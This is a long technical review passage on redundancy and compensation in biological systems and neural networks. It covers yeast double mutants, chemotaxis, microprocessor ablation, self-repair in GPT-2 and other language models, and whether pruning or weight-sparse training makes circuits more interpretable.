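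Similar differences exist between species. Félix and Wagner report that relatives of *C. elegans* form nearly the same pattern of vulval cells by different mechanisms. The worm *Oscheius tipulae* needs the signal from the neighbouring cell at two separate stages. In some *Mesorhabditis* worms, removing that cell doesn't affect the pattern at all.

This kind of degeneracy limits how far an explanation generalises, but it doesn't make any single circuit unreadable. A researcher who could measure the neurons and connections in one animal could simulate that animal's circuit. Two circuits with the same normal behaviour may still respond differently to a new disturbance, as the circuits from the crab's stomach did, so an auditor's safety test on one is weak evidence about the other.

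### How double mutants turn backups into evidence

Geneticists also responded to silent knockouts by deleting genes in pairs. Costanzo, Baryshnikova and colleagues (2010), in *The Genetic Landscape of a Cell*, estimated how well such double mutants grew from the size of their colonies. If two genes don't interact, their effects on growth should multiply. Let W_A and W_B be the growth of the single mutants as a share of normal growth, and W_AB that of the double mutant. The interaction is then

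ε = W_AB − W_A × W_B

If the single mutants grow at 0.9 and 0.8 of the normal rate, the expected rate for the double mutant is 0.72. If it actually grows at 0.40, then ε = −0.32, a negative interaction. ε has the opposite sign from the earlier interaction term because it measures growth instead of damage.

Negative interactions can reveal how genes are organised. Suppose two pathways partly back each other up. Damage to any gene in the first makes the cell depend more on the second, so every gene in the first should interact negatively with every gene in the second. Genes in the same pathway then have similar lists of partners. Within a pathway, a second loss may do little further harm. If growth falls to 0.8 whether the cell loses one of two genes or both, the interaction is positive, with ε = 0.80 − 0.64 = +0.16. Costanzo and colleagues often found that the interactions between two pathways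 were nearly all negative or nearly all positive.

Their 2010 map covered 5.4 million gene pairs and contained about 170,000 interactions. In 2016, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues extended it to about 23 million double mutants and 90% of yeast genes in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. They found around 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. The average gene interacted negatively with about 100 others, or 2% of those tested.

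Grouping genes by the similarity of their interactions revealed a hierarchy. Genes with very similar interactions often belonged to the same pathway or protein complex. These small groups combined into larger ones for processes such as DNA repair, and those combined into groups for compartments such as the nucleus. The clustering method used no information about what the genes did. However, the hierarchy included only the 936 genes with at least one close match, so the rest of the cell may divide up less neatly.

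The map also led to correct predictions about poorly understood genes. One essential gene, which the researchers named *IPA1*, had interactions similar to those of genes that help finish RNA molecules by cutting them and adding a tail. Cells with a defective version of *IPA1* did this badly. Six other poorly understood genes had such similar interactions that they seemed to form a pathway, and the genes they interacted with suggested a role in handling certain amino acids. When the researchers deleted genes from this group, a protein that carries amino acids into the cell ended up in the wrong place, and the cells took up less of the amino acid phenylalanine.

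So backups helped to reveal these genes' roles instead of hiding them. This is good evidence against the claim that redundancy defeats most kinds of analysis. It fits both the clarity view's claim that redundancy mainly defeats the analysis of one part at a time and the budget view's claim that better analysis takes more work.

The 2016 map took a lot of work. It required nearly 4,000 times as many strains as the single-deletion collection, and the paper has 54 authors. Since yeast dies without its essential genes, the researchers also had to make 2,001 strains in which one of these genes works poorly at higher temperatures. Testing every set of three genes would be much harder, because 6,000 genes form about 36 billion triples.

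Triple deletions matter because double deletions can miss functions that have more than one backup. Costanzo and colleagues found that genes for one large family of transporter proteins had fewer interactions than usual, and they attribute this to extensive backup within the family. If a cell has three interchangeable transporters, it can lose any two without harm, so neither single nor double deletions reveal their function. About 1,000 genes in the 2016 map had few interactions and gave little information about their function. The researchers suggest that other conditions or mutations might reveal more about some of them.

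The maps are also better at suggesting what a gene does than at ruling out failures. The 2010 map recovered only about 35% of the negative interactions that earlier studies had reported. Some of those reports may have been wrong, but the absence of an interaction between two genes on the map doesn't prove that the cell would survive losing both. A gene's place in a group also doesn't explain how its protein works. The researchers needed separate experiments to establish that for *IPA1* and the six obscure genes.

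### A robust system that follows a simple rule

One equation explains why bacterial chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria towards food and away from harmful chemicals, is robust. *E. coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling, which points it in a new random direction. Active receptors make it tumble. An attractant such as the amino acid aspartate makes the receptors less active, so the cell swims straight for longer before tumbling. If the attractant then stays at a constant level, receptor activity returns almost exactly to its previous level. This return, called adaptation, leaves the cell ready to detect the next change.

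Barkai and Leibler (1997) proposed a mechanism in *Robustness in Simple Biochemical Networks*. Let A be the activity of the receptors and m the average number of methyl groups (small chemical tags) on them. More tags make a receptor more active. An enzyme called CheR adds tags at a constant rate r. Another, CheB, removes them only from active receptors, at the rate bA. The number of tags therefore changes at the rate

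dm/dt = r − bA = b(A* − A), where A* = r/b

This is the same rule as in the controller described earlier, with A* as the target. Activity therefore returns to A* at any concentration of attractant, as long as the receptors have room for more tags. Engineers call the rule integral feedback because m adds up all past differences between A* and A.

For example, if r = 1 and b = 4, activity settles at 0.25. Suppose an attractant reduces it to 0.10. CheR still adds tags at a rate of 1, but CheB now removes them at a rate of only 0.4. Tags accumulate, and activity rises back to 0.25. If the cell made enough CheR to double r, activity would settle at 0.50 instead, but would still return exactly to that level after a disturbance.

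Alon and colleagues (1999) tested this prediction in *Robustness in Bacterial Chemotaxis* by changing how much of each protein the bacteria made, in one case by a factor of about fifty. The cells' usual tumbling rate and the time they took to adapt varied widely, but the precision of adaptation hardly changed.

The equation also identifies which chemical detail matters. Suppose that CheB removed tags from inactive receptors too, adding a term −cm to the rate. If A = m − L, where L is the effect of the attractant, activity would settle at

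A = (r − cL) / (b + c)

L now appears in the answer, so adaptation is no longer exact. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) went further in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Bacterial Chemotaxis Through Integral Feedback Control*, showing that a system needs integral feedback to adapt exactly despite variation in its parts. One of them, John Doyle, had also developed the forest model with Carlson. An investigator who observes this kind of robustness therefore knows to look for integral feedback.

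Bacterial chemotaxis supports the clarity view, but only for robustness to changes in surroundings and protein levels. The mechanism fails if the bacterium loses either the enzyme CheR or the enzyme CheB. Bacteria without CheR rarely tumble, and those without CheB tumble almost constantly. Because neither enzyme has an effective backup, single knockouts give strong clues to their roles.

### The same methods on a microprocessor

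When an analysis of a brain or cell fails, redundancy is an obvious possible cause. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested common neuroscience methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that has little redundancy and whose workings engineers understand completely. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

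Jonas and Kording disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games.

About 45% of the single ablations had no visible effect. Redundancy is an unlikely explanation, because the chip's designers tried to keep it small and cheap and had little reason to include spares. More likely, the games didn't use every function of the chip while they were starting, and the test missed subtler faults. A large share of ablations with no visible effect is therefore poor evidence of redundancy, in a chip or in a cell.

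The ablations that did have an effect were also easy to misread. Some transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games, yet none of them is specific to Donkey Kong. They probably carry out simple operations that the game happens to need. Jonas and Kording also looked for patterns in the chip's activity. They found some real signals, such as the clock, but did not learn how the chip processes information.

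Joint ablations would not have solved this problem, because the investigators lacked good concepts for describing the results, such as registers (small stores for data) and adders. Yeast geneticists were better placed because they could compare their groups of genes with decades of earlier research on what many of those genes do.

Jonas and Kording's experiment doesn't show that redundancy is harmless, since backups could make a hard problem harder. Brains also differ from microprocessors in many ways, and some methods may work better on brains. To measure how much harder redundancy makes analysis, researchers could apply the same methods to two chips that run the same programs, only one of which has backup parts.

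## Does compensation in language models defeat circuit analysis?

Compensation should be easier to study in a language model than in yeast, because researchers can read and overwrite any value inside the model and repeat the experiment as often as necessary. Biologists can't do this with a living cell. Even so, compensation surprised the researchers who first searched language models for circuits. When they removed parts that seemed important, the models often kept working because other parts made up for the loss. Recent work offers better ways to find those other parts, and suggests that some of the apparent repair was already in place before the removal.

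### How a language model adds up its answer

The language models in this section are all transformers. They read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes through a series of layers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process the information at each token separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons. Each head and each MLP layer adds its output to the stream. At the end, the model rescales the stream and converts it into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

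Because the outputs add up, researchers can calculate how much a head contributes to a logit directly. This is its direct effect. A head can also influence later components, so the result of ablating it may be quite different. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define compensation, which they call self-repair, as the gap between the two:

compensation = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

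Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Researchers typically find a circuit by ablating components on prompts that bring out one behaviour and keeping the components whose removal noticeably changes that behaviour. Compensation can make an important head look minor, and this method may miss its backup entirely.

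### The discovery of compensation, 2022 to 2024

Kevin Wang and colleagues found the first well-known case of compensation in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Three attention heads, called "name movers", do most of the copying of the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated them, eight "backup name movers" did much of the copying instead.

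*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intact model's logit for the correct name exceeded its logit for the other name by 2.57. Ablating all three name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, because the combined direct effect of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate ablations added together. The interaction term is therefore positive, as for the OR gate, although these backups already had some direct effect in the intact model.

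Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that dropout isn't necessary by finding compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without it. They ablated whole layers instead of single heads, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport a player is known for.

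The model compensated in two ways. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more, a response called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. For attention layer 23 of 32, the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation, nearly all of which came from MLP layers.

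These experiments used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated individual heads on up to a million tokens of ordinary text from the models' training data. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed compensation, but it was partial, and for a single head it varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it more than made up for the missing head, so the model predicted better without it. Rushing and Nanda thought a single, simple explanation was unlikely.

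They traced part of the effect to the final rescaling step, which divides the stream by its overall size, S. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In an invented example, a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and S/S′ = 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a rescaling of only 2% offsets more than half of the loss. By a rough estimate, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

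Some of the rest came from small numbers of neurons. In a test on Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of tokens. Backups identified on one set of prompts may therefore not be the ones that compensate on another.

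Compensation only partly defeats circuit analysis. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so an experimenter who measures only half of a major head's effect will still notice it. Errors are more likely for heads near the cut-off and for backups that do little until something else fails.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

Gong and colleagues prove that no measurement of individual components in the intact model can reliably detect a completely dormant backup, because it can look identical to a useless component. Their method starts by removing the main heads, then scores every other head by how much more it matters afterwards:

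score = effect of ablating the head without the main heads − effect of ablating it with them

GPT-2 Small has 144 heads. Once three main heads are known, the method takes two tests for each of the other 141 plus two reference runs, or 284 in total. Testing every pair of heads would take 10,296.

The method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score based on the intact model managed 67%, and guessing would give 50%. Removing three other heads instead, which did similar damage, lowered the method's result from 94% to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of specific heads rather than to damage in general. The ranking also helped complete the circuit. Gong and colleagues measured how far a circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the whole model's response. The gap was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.30 for the published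 circuit with them, and 0.24 when they added the eight highest-scoring heads instead.

So removing one part helps to expose its backup, much as double mutants did in yeast. But the researcher must already know the main heads, and the evidence from other behaviours is weaker. Across twelve tests on four mechanisms, the scores agreed with a separate measure of compensation in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other language models, the selected heads completed a circuit better than random heads, but they beat the next-best heads of the same type in only five of the models.

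### When repair is a fixed slope

These studies don't establish whether a backup switches on when something fails or always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for the second in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They varied the damage in steps, because an ordinary ablation gives only one data point, which can't distinguish a switch from a proportional response.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They set these "verdict neurons" to various levels and measured how later parts of the model responded.

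Let a be a verdict neuron's normal activity on a statement, and m the midpoint between that and its activity on the partner statement. The experimenter sets the activity to

m + λ(a − m)

where λ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was. A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron the activity that belongs to the opposite statement.

Suppose the activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m = 4. Setting the neuron to zero, a common form of ablation, is then a dose of (0 − 4)/(6 − 4) = −2. The experimenter meant to remove the signal but has reversed and doubled it. Replacing activity with an average is more neutral overall, but still gives each prompt a different dose. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated these doses for two of GPT-2's name movers, 8% of prompt pairs fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for one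 head and 40% for the other. Uneven doses may explain some of the noise in earlier studies, although Ahmad's team did not reanalyse those studies.

Next they examined 81 "directions" that lie downstream of the verdict neurons. A direction is a single neuron, or a fixed pattern that a head or an MLP layer can write into the stream. They measured a direction's contribution, E, by giving it the activity it would have on the partner statement and recording how far the margin for the correct verdict fell. A positive E means that the direction supports the correct verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. For 68 of the 81, the contribution depended reliably on the dose and roughly followed a straight line:

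E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the verdict neurons. For 52 directions γ was negative, and Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. The other 16 had a positive γ and passed the signal on.

One counterweight in the Mistral model has own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. It contributes −0.79 in the undamaged model, opposing the correct verdict, and −0.39 at a dose of 0. The neuron opposes the verdict less because the signal it responds to is weaker, but someone who compared only these two states would see it make up for 0.40 of the loss and might call that repair.

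The name "counterweight" is slightly misleading for about ten of the 52. According to the fitted values, their own term is large enough that they support the correct verdict in the undamaged model. But their support grows as the signal weakens, so they still respond against the verdict neurons.

### How to tell a counterweight from a backup

A counterweight can look like a backup in joint ablations. Rushing and Nanda describe an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. With x = 1, the intact output is 0.3. The table compares the fall in output after each ablation with the corresponding fall for the earlier OR gate.

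| Second part | D(main part) | D(second part) | D(both) | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup (OR gate) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterweight | 0.3 | -0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both interaction terms are positive, but an auditor can detect only the counterweight without first damaging something else, because ablating it alone raises the output by 0.7. If its response also follows a known linear relationship, the auditor can predict how much it will appear to compensate for a partial loss. To that extent, the compensation is a readable property of the intact model.

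The evidence that the response is linear is good but limited. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these two doses, depending on the model. But both doses lie within the fitted range, where any smooth curve would do fairly well, and a slightly curved line fit better. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and is no longer linear. The data points are also averages over hundreds of statement pairs, which could hide an abrupt switch that happens at a different dose for each pair.

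The weights partly predict which later directions will respond more strongly than others. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely what the verdict neurons write into the stream matches what each later direction reads from it. The rank correlation between this match and the size of γ was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match does not predict exactly how strongly a direction will respond, or whether it will act for or against the signal.

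Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. Of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, seven followed it, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far (−0.89) belonged to a head that other researchers had already found to suppress whatever token the model is currently predicting. Another head seemed to break the law because its response was curved, but it received much of the signal through the suppressing head. When they also controlled the suppressing head, the response became linear.

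They conclude that the backup behaviour reported in GPT-2 is the release of a coupling that was already active. This is convincing for the suppressing head. The backup name movers need a different explanation, because fading opposition can only raise a contribution to zero, whereas Gong and colleagues found that the backups' direct effect was positive from the start and roughly tripled. These heads may also respond along a fixed slope, but they supply extra support for the right name.

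All the main results come from one true-or-false task, measured at one token. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". Directions without such clear labels may behave differently, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about networks in general. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. One likely reason is that replacing a neuron's activity with a realistic value need not shrink the stream, whereas removing a head usually does.

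### How much ablation an explanation should survive

Compensation also raises the question of what it means to call a part unimportant. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small, 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. About 10,000 of the pieces had a noticeable effect. A second network estimated which of these the model needed at each token, with an average of 205 per token.

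A lenient test of such an explanation removes all the unneeded pieces at once and checks that the output stays the same. This test can miss pieces that matter if they cancel out. If one adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, although each has a large effect. The test would even accept an invented explanation that is just a table of answers, with a separate piece for every input, built to reproduce the right output for that input alone. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the output to stay the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is removed, fully or partly. The table would fail this stricter test because leaving some of the other inputs' pieces in place would change the output.

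There are too many combinations to check, so they used an algorithm that searches for the most harmful ones. They measured the harm by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces change the output drastically.

Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but they don't think an explanation should have to hold under every combination of ablations. Thousands of unused pieces each interfere slightly with the output, and an adversary can pick a set whose interference adds up. Demanding complete robustness could therefore rule out short explanations that are accurate in almost every case. They have no full answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest judging explanations by the ablations people are likely to perform.

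That is a sensible standard for someone who wants to edit a model, but it is less suitable for an auditor who must show that a certain failure cannot occur, because the harmful combination may be one nobody thought to try.

Even the strict test doesn't guarantee a full list of backups. If a network has two interchangeable copies of a mechanism, an explanation can classify the first as needed and the second as unneeded. Removing the second, alone or with any other unneeded pieces, then does no harm, so the explanation passes. The method also favours explanations with few needed pieces, which favours leaving the second copy out. An auditor who relied on this explanation could make the same mistake as with the two-copy circuit.

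### The same computation under different weights

Even a complete circuit might describe only one trained model, because training can produce the same behaviour with very different weights. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for what such models have in common. An "algorithmic core" is a small set of dimensions in a model's internal state that is enough to perform a task, and removing it ruins performance on that task. Each dimension can be a mixture of many neurons.

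Schiffman trained three small transformers, each from a different random start, to predict a random process with four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common. Yet in each model, 3 of the 64 dimensions were enough for the task, and removing them cut accuracy to chance. These dimensions pointed in nearly unrelated directions across the models but carried almost the same information, with correlations of about 0.99.

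Larger models also shared some structure. In six language models, from GPT-2 Small to one with 32 billion parameters, a single dimension controlled whether the model produced a singular or a plural verb. Reversing it made the models write phrases such as "all men is created equal". Positions along this dimension correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. An explanation based on such a dimension could apply to many models, even if a list of heads and neurons would not.

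The results were less clear-cut on the indirect-object task. Schiffman first looked for a core at the last token of the prompt and found one that was sufficient but not necessary, since removing it left the behaviour largely intact. Adding a second site, the repeated name, solved most of the problem. Across the six models, 6 to 51 dimensions at the two sites were enough to do the task, but reducing performance to near chance required removing 16 to 143. The difference is a rough measure of redundancy.

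Another experiment suggests that weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights during training, can create such redundancy. Schiffman used it while training small transformers to add numbers modulo 53, which works like adding hours on a 53-hour clock. After the models had learned the task, further training expanded their cores from about 15 dimensions to 50. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number that had to be removed before the models failed rose sharply. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after the models had learned the task, the cores stayed compact.

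Simple arithmetic shows why smaller weights can mean more copies. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a task needs a total strength of 1, and n equally good mechanisms can share it. Each then needs a strength of 1/n, and the penalty is

n × (1/n)² = 1/n

The total penalty is 1 with one mechanism and about 0.04 with 26, the number available in this task. The real mechanisms are not equally useful, but Schiffman shows that the solution with the lowest penalty still uses all of them.

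So redundancy can grow without any selection for robustness to damage. In these models, the smallest sufficient set, whose size is one measure of legibility, stayed about the same size, but the full list of working parts got longer.

### Does compensation make a model robust?

Compensation protects a model only if the model is better off after damage than it would have been without it. By this standard, counterweights protect very little against the loss of a part. In the example above, losing the main part leaves an output of 0 with or without the counterweight. The output falls by only 0.3 because the counterweight had already reduced it from 1 to 0.3. The counterweight would help more if the main part's signal were reversed, since the output would then be −0.3 instead of −1.

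Rescaling is not much protection either. It multiplies the logits by nearly the same factor, so it can hardly change which token comes first.

The backup name movers protect the model. GPT-2 kept 89% of its margin without its three main heads, and the margin fell by a further 0.57 when Gong and colleagues stopped the backups from responding. But the ablations in these studies never occur in normal use, and McGrath and colleagues remark that protection against them looks like a waste of parameters. They speculate that training may sometimes break parts of a network, and that backups are useful only when that happens.

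Rushing and Nanda suggest that backups may be a by-product of how these models work. If the stream holds a draft answer and each layer fills in what is missing, a later head will do a job that an earlier one has left undone. The backup heads in GPT-2 act as ordinary name movers on some other text, which supports this suggestion. On this view, they would be an example of degeneracy. But some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups, which counts against it. Either way, the protection is partial and varies too much from token to token for an engineer to rely on it.

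The evidence so far suggests that single ablation is a poor tool for circuit analysis, not that compensation makes models opaque. In the most closely studied case, in GPT-2 Small, researchers have identified the backups, measured their effect and found a way to detect them that takes fairly little compute. But GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, while a large model has thousands of heads and far more neurons, some of which compensate only on certain prompts. Researchers may not need to find every backup to explain how such a model normally produces a behaviour. They do need to find them all to show that the behaviour cannot return after they remove the main circuit, and no current method guarantees a complete list.

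## Does removing redundancy make a neural network readable?

If no method can list every backup in a network, an engineer could try deleting them instead. Pruning means deleting weights or units from a trained network while trying to keep its performance. Engineers use it mainly to save memory and energy, but it also tests the opacity view's prediction that a network with less redundancy will be easier to read and less able to survive damage. In the most thorough test so far, pruned networks were more fragile but no easier to read. Networks trained with very few connections from the start do have smaller circuits, but they need a lot of computation, and it isn't clear how well they survive damage.

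### How pruning works

The simplest method is magnitude pruning. The engineer trains a network, ranks its weights by absolute value, and sets the smallest ones to zero. Training only the remaining weights then recovers some of the lost accuracy. The engineer can repeat this cycle until accuracy starts to fall.

Size is only a rough guide to a weight's importance. Suppose one weight is 0.1 and its input is typically 10, while another is 0.5 and its input is typically 0.4. The first contributes about 1.0 and the second about 0.2, but magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1 weight first because it is smaller. A newer method called Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input, so it would delete the 0.5 weight first.

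Frankle and Bau (2019) note in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* that pruning can make many networks about ten times smaller without reducing their accuracy. In the same year, Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller network that could learn the task about as well and as quickly by itself. To find these "winning tickets", they trained a network, pruned it, reset the surviving weights to their starting values and trained it again.

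These results suggest that a trained network might consist of a small working part and a lot of surplus, like Langdon's evolved programs. If so, pruning should expose the working part, but neural networks may not be structured this way.

### Random subsets that work as well as the whole

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) gives one reason to doubt that removing redundancy makes a network readable. It reports that many random subsets of a layer's neurons can perform about as well as the whole layer on a variety of tasks. In a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on adversarial images, a random 10% of the neurons in a layer gave a representation more than 90% similar to the full layer's. The similarity measure compares which images each set of neurons represents similarly. Redundancy varied with the task and was much lower in a network with ordinary training.

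This redundancy is like that of an opinion poll, in which a random sample of voters gives nearly the same result as the whole electorate. No particular voter stands in for another, as a backup part would. Polling fewer people is cheaper, but it doesn't explain why they vote as they do. Similarly, a pruned layer may be a smaller sample of neurons that are each as hard to read as before.

### Are the neurons people can name the ones that matter?

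Pruning could still help if it removed mainly the confusing units and left the ones that people can name. Early ablation experiments made this seem unlikely. Morcos and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), found that image classifiers that were more robust to losing single units did better on new images. They also measured each unit's class selectivity, or how much more strongly it responds to one class of image than to others. A highly selective unit is easy to name, such as a cat detector. Yet in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage (rank correlation −0.43). Early layers accounted for most of this correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

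These results came from ablating one unit at a time and measuring overall accuracy, and both choices can hide a unit's importance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some units matter for particular classes. If ablating a unit lowers accuracy on one of a thousand classes by 50 points, average accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), discuss a study that ablated many units together and found that selectivity was beneficial after all. They suggest that redundancy among units may explain the difference.

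Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalising networks for having class-selective units during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from this work that networks don't need class selectivity and that it sometimes makes them worse. It may still help at the start, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found it important for learning in the first few passes through the data.

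But a class is only one kind of concept. A unit that responds to fur or vertical edges has a clear role even though it responds to many classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study in which ablating units tuned to edge orientation did more harm than ablating others. So the experiments show that class detectors are a poor guide to how a classifier works, but they don't show that readable units are unimportant in general.

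### Pruned networks are more fragile and no easier to read

Frankle and Bau tested whether pruning changes the number of interpretable units in a network. They used network dissection, which checks how closely each unit's activity matches concepts that people have labelled in images. A ResNet-50 kept the same number of interpretable units until more than 90% of its weights were removed. By this measure, removing most of the weights made the network neither more nor less legible.

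In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) used a different automated score and also found no significant relationship between the share of weights pruned and interpretability (correlation 0.09). They point out that a nearly useless network can get a high score of this kind. For example, a network that mainly distinguishes colours could have very predictable units.

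Both studies looked at units separately, so they could have missed a simplification in how units work together. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, looked for this in vision transformers, which are image classifiers with an architecture similar to a language model's. The main model had 74,160 nodes, each a single activation or a part of an attention head. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small circuit that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class with every other node fixed at its average value. Pruned models are usually trained further, which can itself change how a model works, so Zhang also gave the unpruned model the same extra training.

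| Model | Accuracy | Average circuit, as a share of all nodes | Share of accuracy kept after ablating a random 10% of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 15.0% | 76% |
| Further training only | 81.6% | About 15% | 74% |
| 70% of weights pruned | 80.4% | 15.8% | 50% |
| 90% of weights pruned | 61.5% | 15.8% | 2% |

The models in the second and third rows are the fairest to compare because they are almost equally accurate. With a tenth of their nodes ablated, the unpruned model would get about 60% of images right and the pruned model about 40%. Pruning made the model considerably less robust to damage and its circuits slightly larger.

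The pruned circuits look simpler when measured in weights instead of nodes only because pruning deleted weights throughout the network. They contain about a third as many weights at 70% pruning and a ninth as many at 90%, but their share of the remaining weights is at least as large as before. Pruning also makes the weights fall into cleaner clusters, but this didn't make the circuits smaller.

Two features of the method could have biased the comparison. First, rescaling can compensate for removed nodes, as it does in language models. Zhang limited rescaling because otherwise pruned circuits can look smaller than they are. Second, the search ablates most of the network, so a fragile network may need a larger circuit just to keep working. When Zhang replaced nodes with their values on other images instead of their average values, one 70%-pruned model still had larger circuits than the original,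 but a 90%-pruned one showed no clear difference. The finding that circuits don't shrink is therefore better supported than the finding that they grow.

The experiment covered only two models from one family, and only the deletion of individual weights after training. The deletions made the models less robust but no more legible. Within those limits, this is strong evidence against the opacity view's claim that removing redundancy makes a network more legible.

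### Which classes pruning harms

The loss of accuracy was also uneven. In a separate test without further training, Zhang deleted 70% of the weights, and accuracy on pictures of American alligators dropped from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the original circuit for alligators brought it back to 92%. Over all 100 classes, restoring weights this way recovered 93% of the lost probability on the right class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere recovered at most 42%.

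Earlier work by Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruning does the most harm to rare classes and unusual images, and that it makes classifiers more sensitive to corrupted inputs. These effects may not show up in average accuracy, so an auditor who approved the original model would have to check the pruned one too. The original model's circuits could help, because classes with larger circuits tended to lose more accuracy after heavy pruning (rank correlation about 0.4).

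### Training with sparse weights from the start

Zhang suspects that pruning fails to simplify circuits because ordinary training has already organised the computation around a dense set of connections, and deleting some of them doesn't reorganise it. A network trained with few connections might organise its computation differently.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of activations to be nonzero at any time. With so few connections per neuron, the network cannot easily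 spread a concept over many of its parts, which should reduce superposition.

To measure legibility, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code. For each task, an algorithm gave every node an on-off switch and searched for the smallest set of nodes that still did the task well. A node is a very small unit, such as a neuron or a single channel (one of the numbers in the residual stream or in an attention head). A switched-off node stays at its average value. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

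When sparse and dense models predicted code equally well, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections. When Gao and colleagues deleted only the circuit, the model's performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits seem necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

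1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is active for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it to the current token. A positive signal favours a double mark and a negative one favours a single mark.

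A person can check this explanation against every weight involved. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so an investigator might even find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

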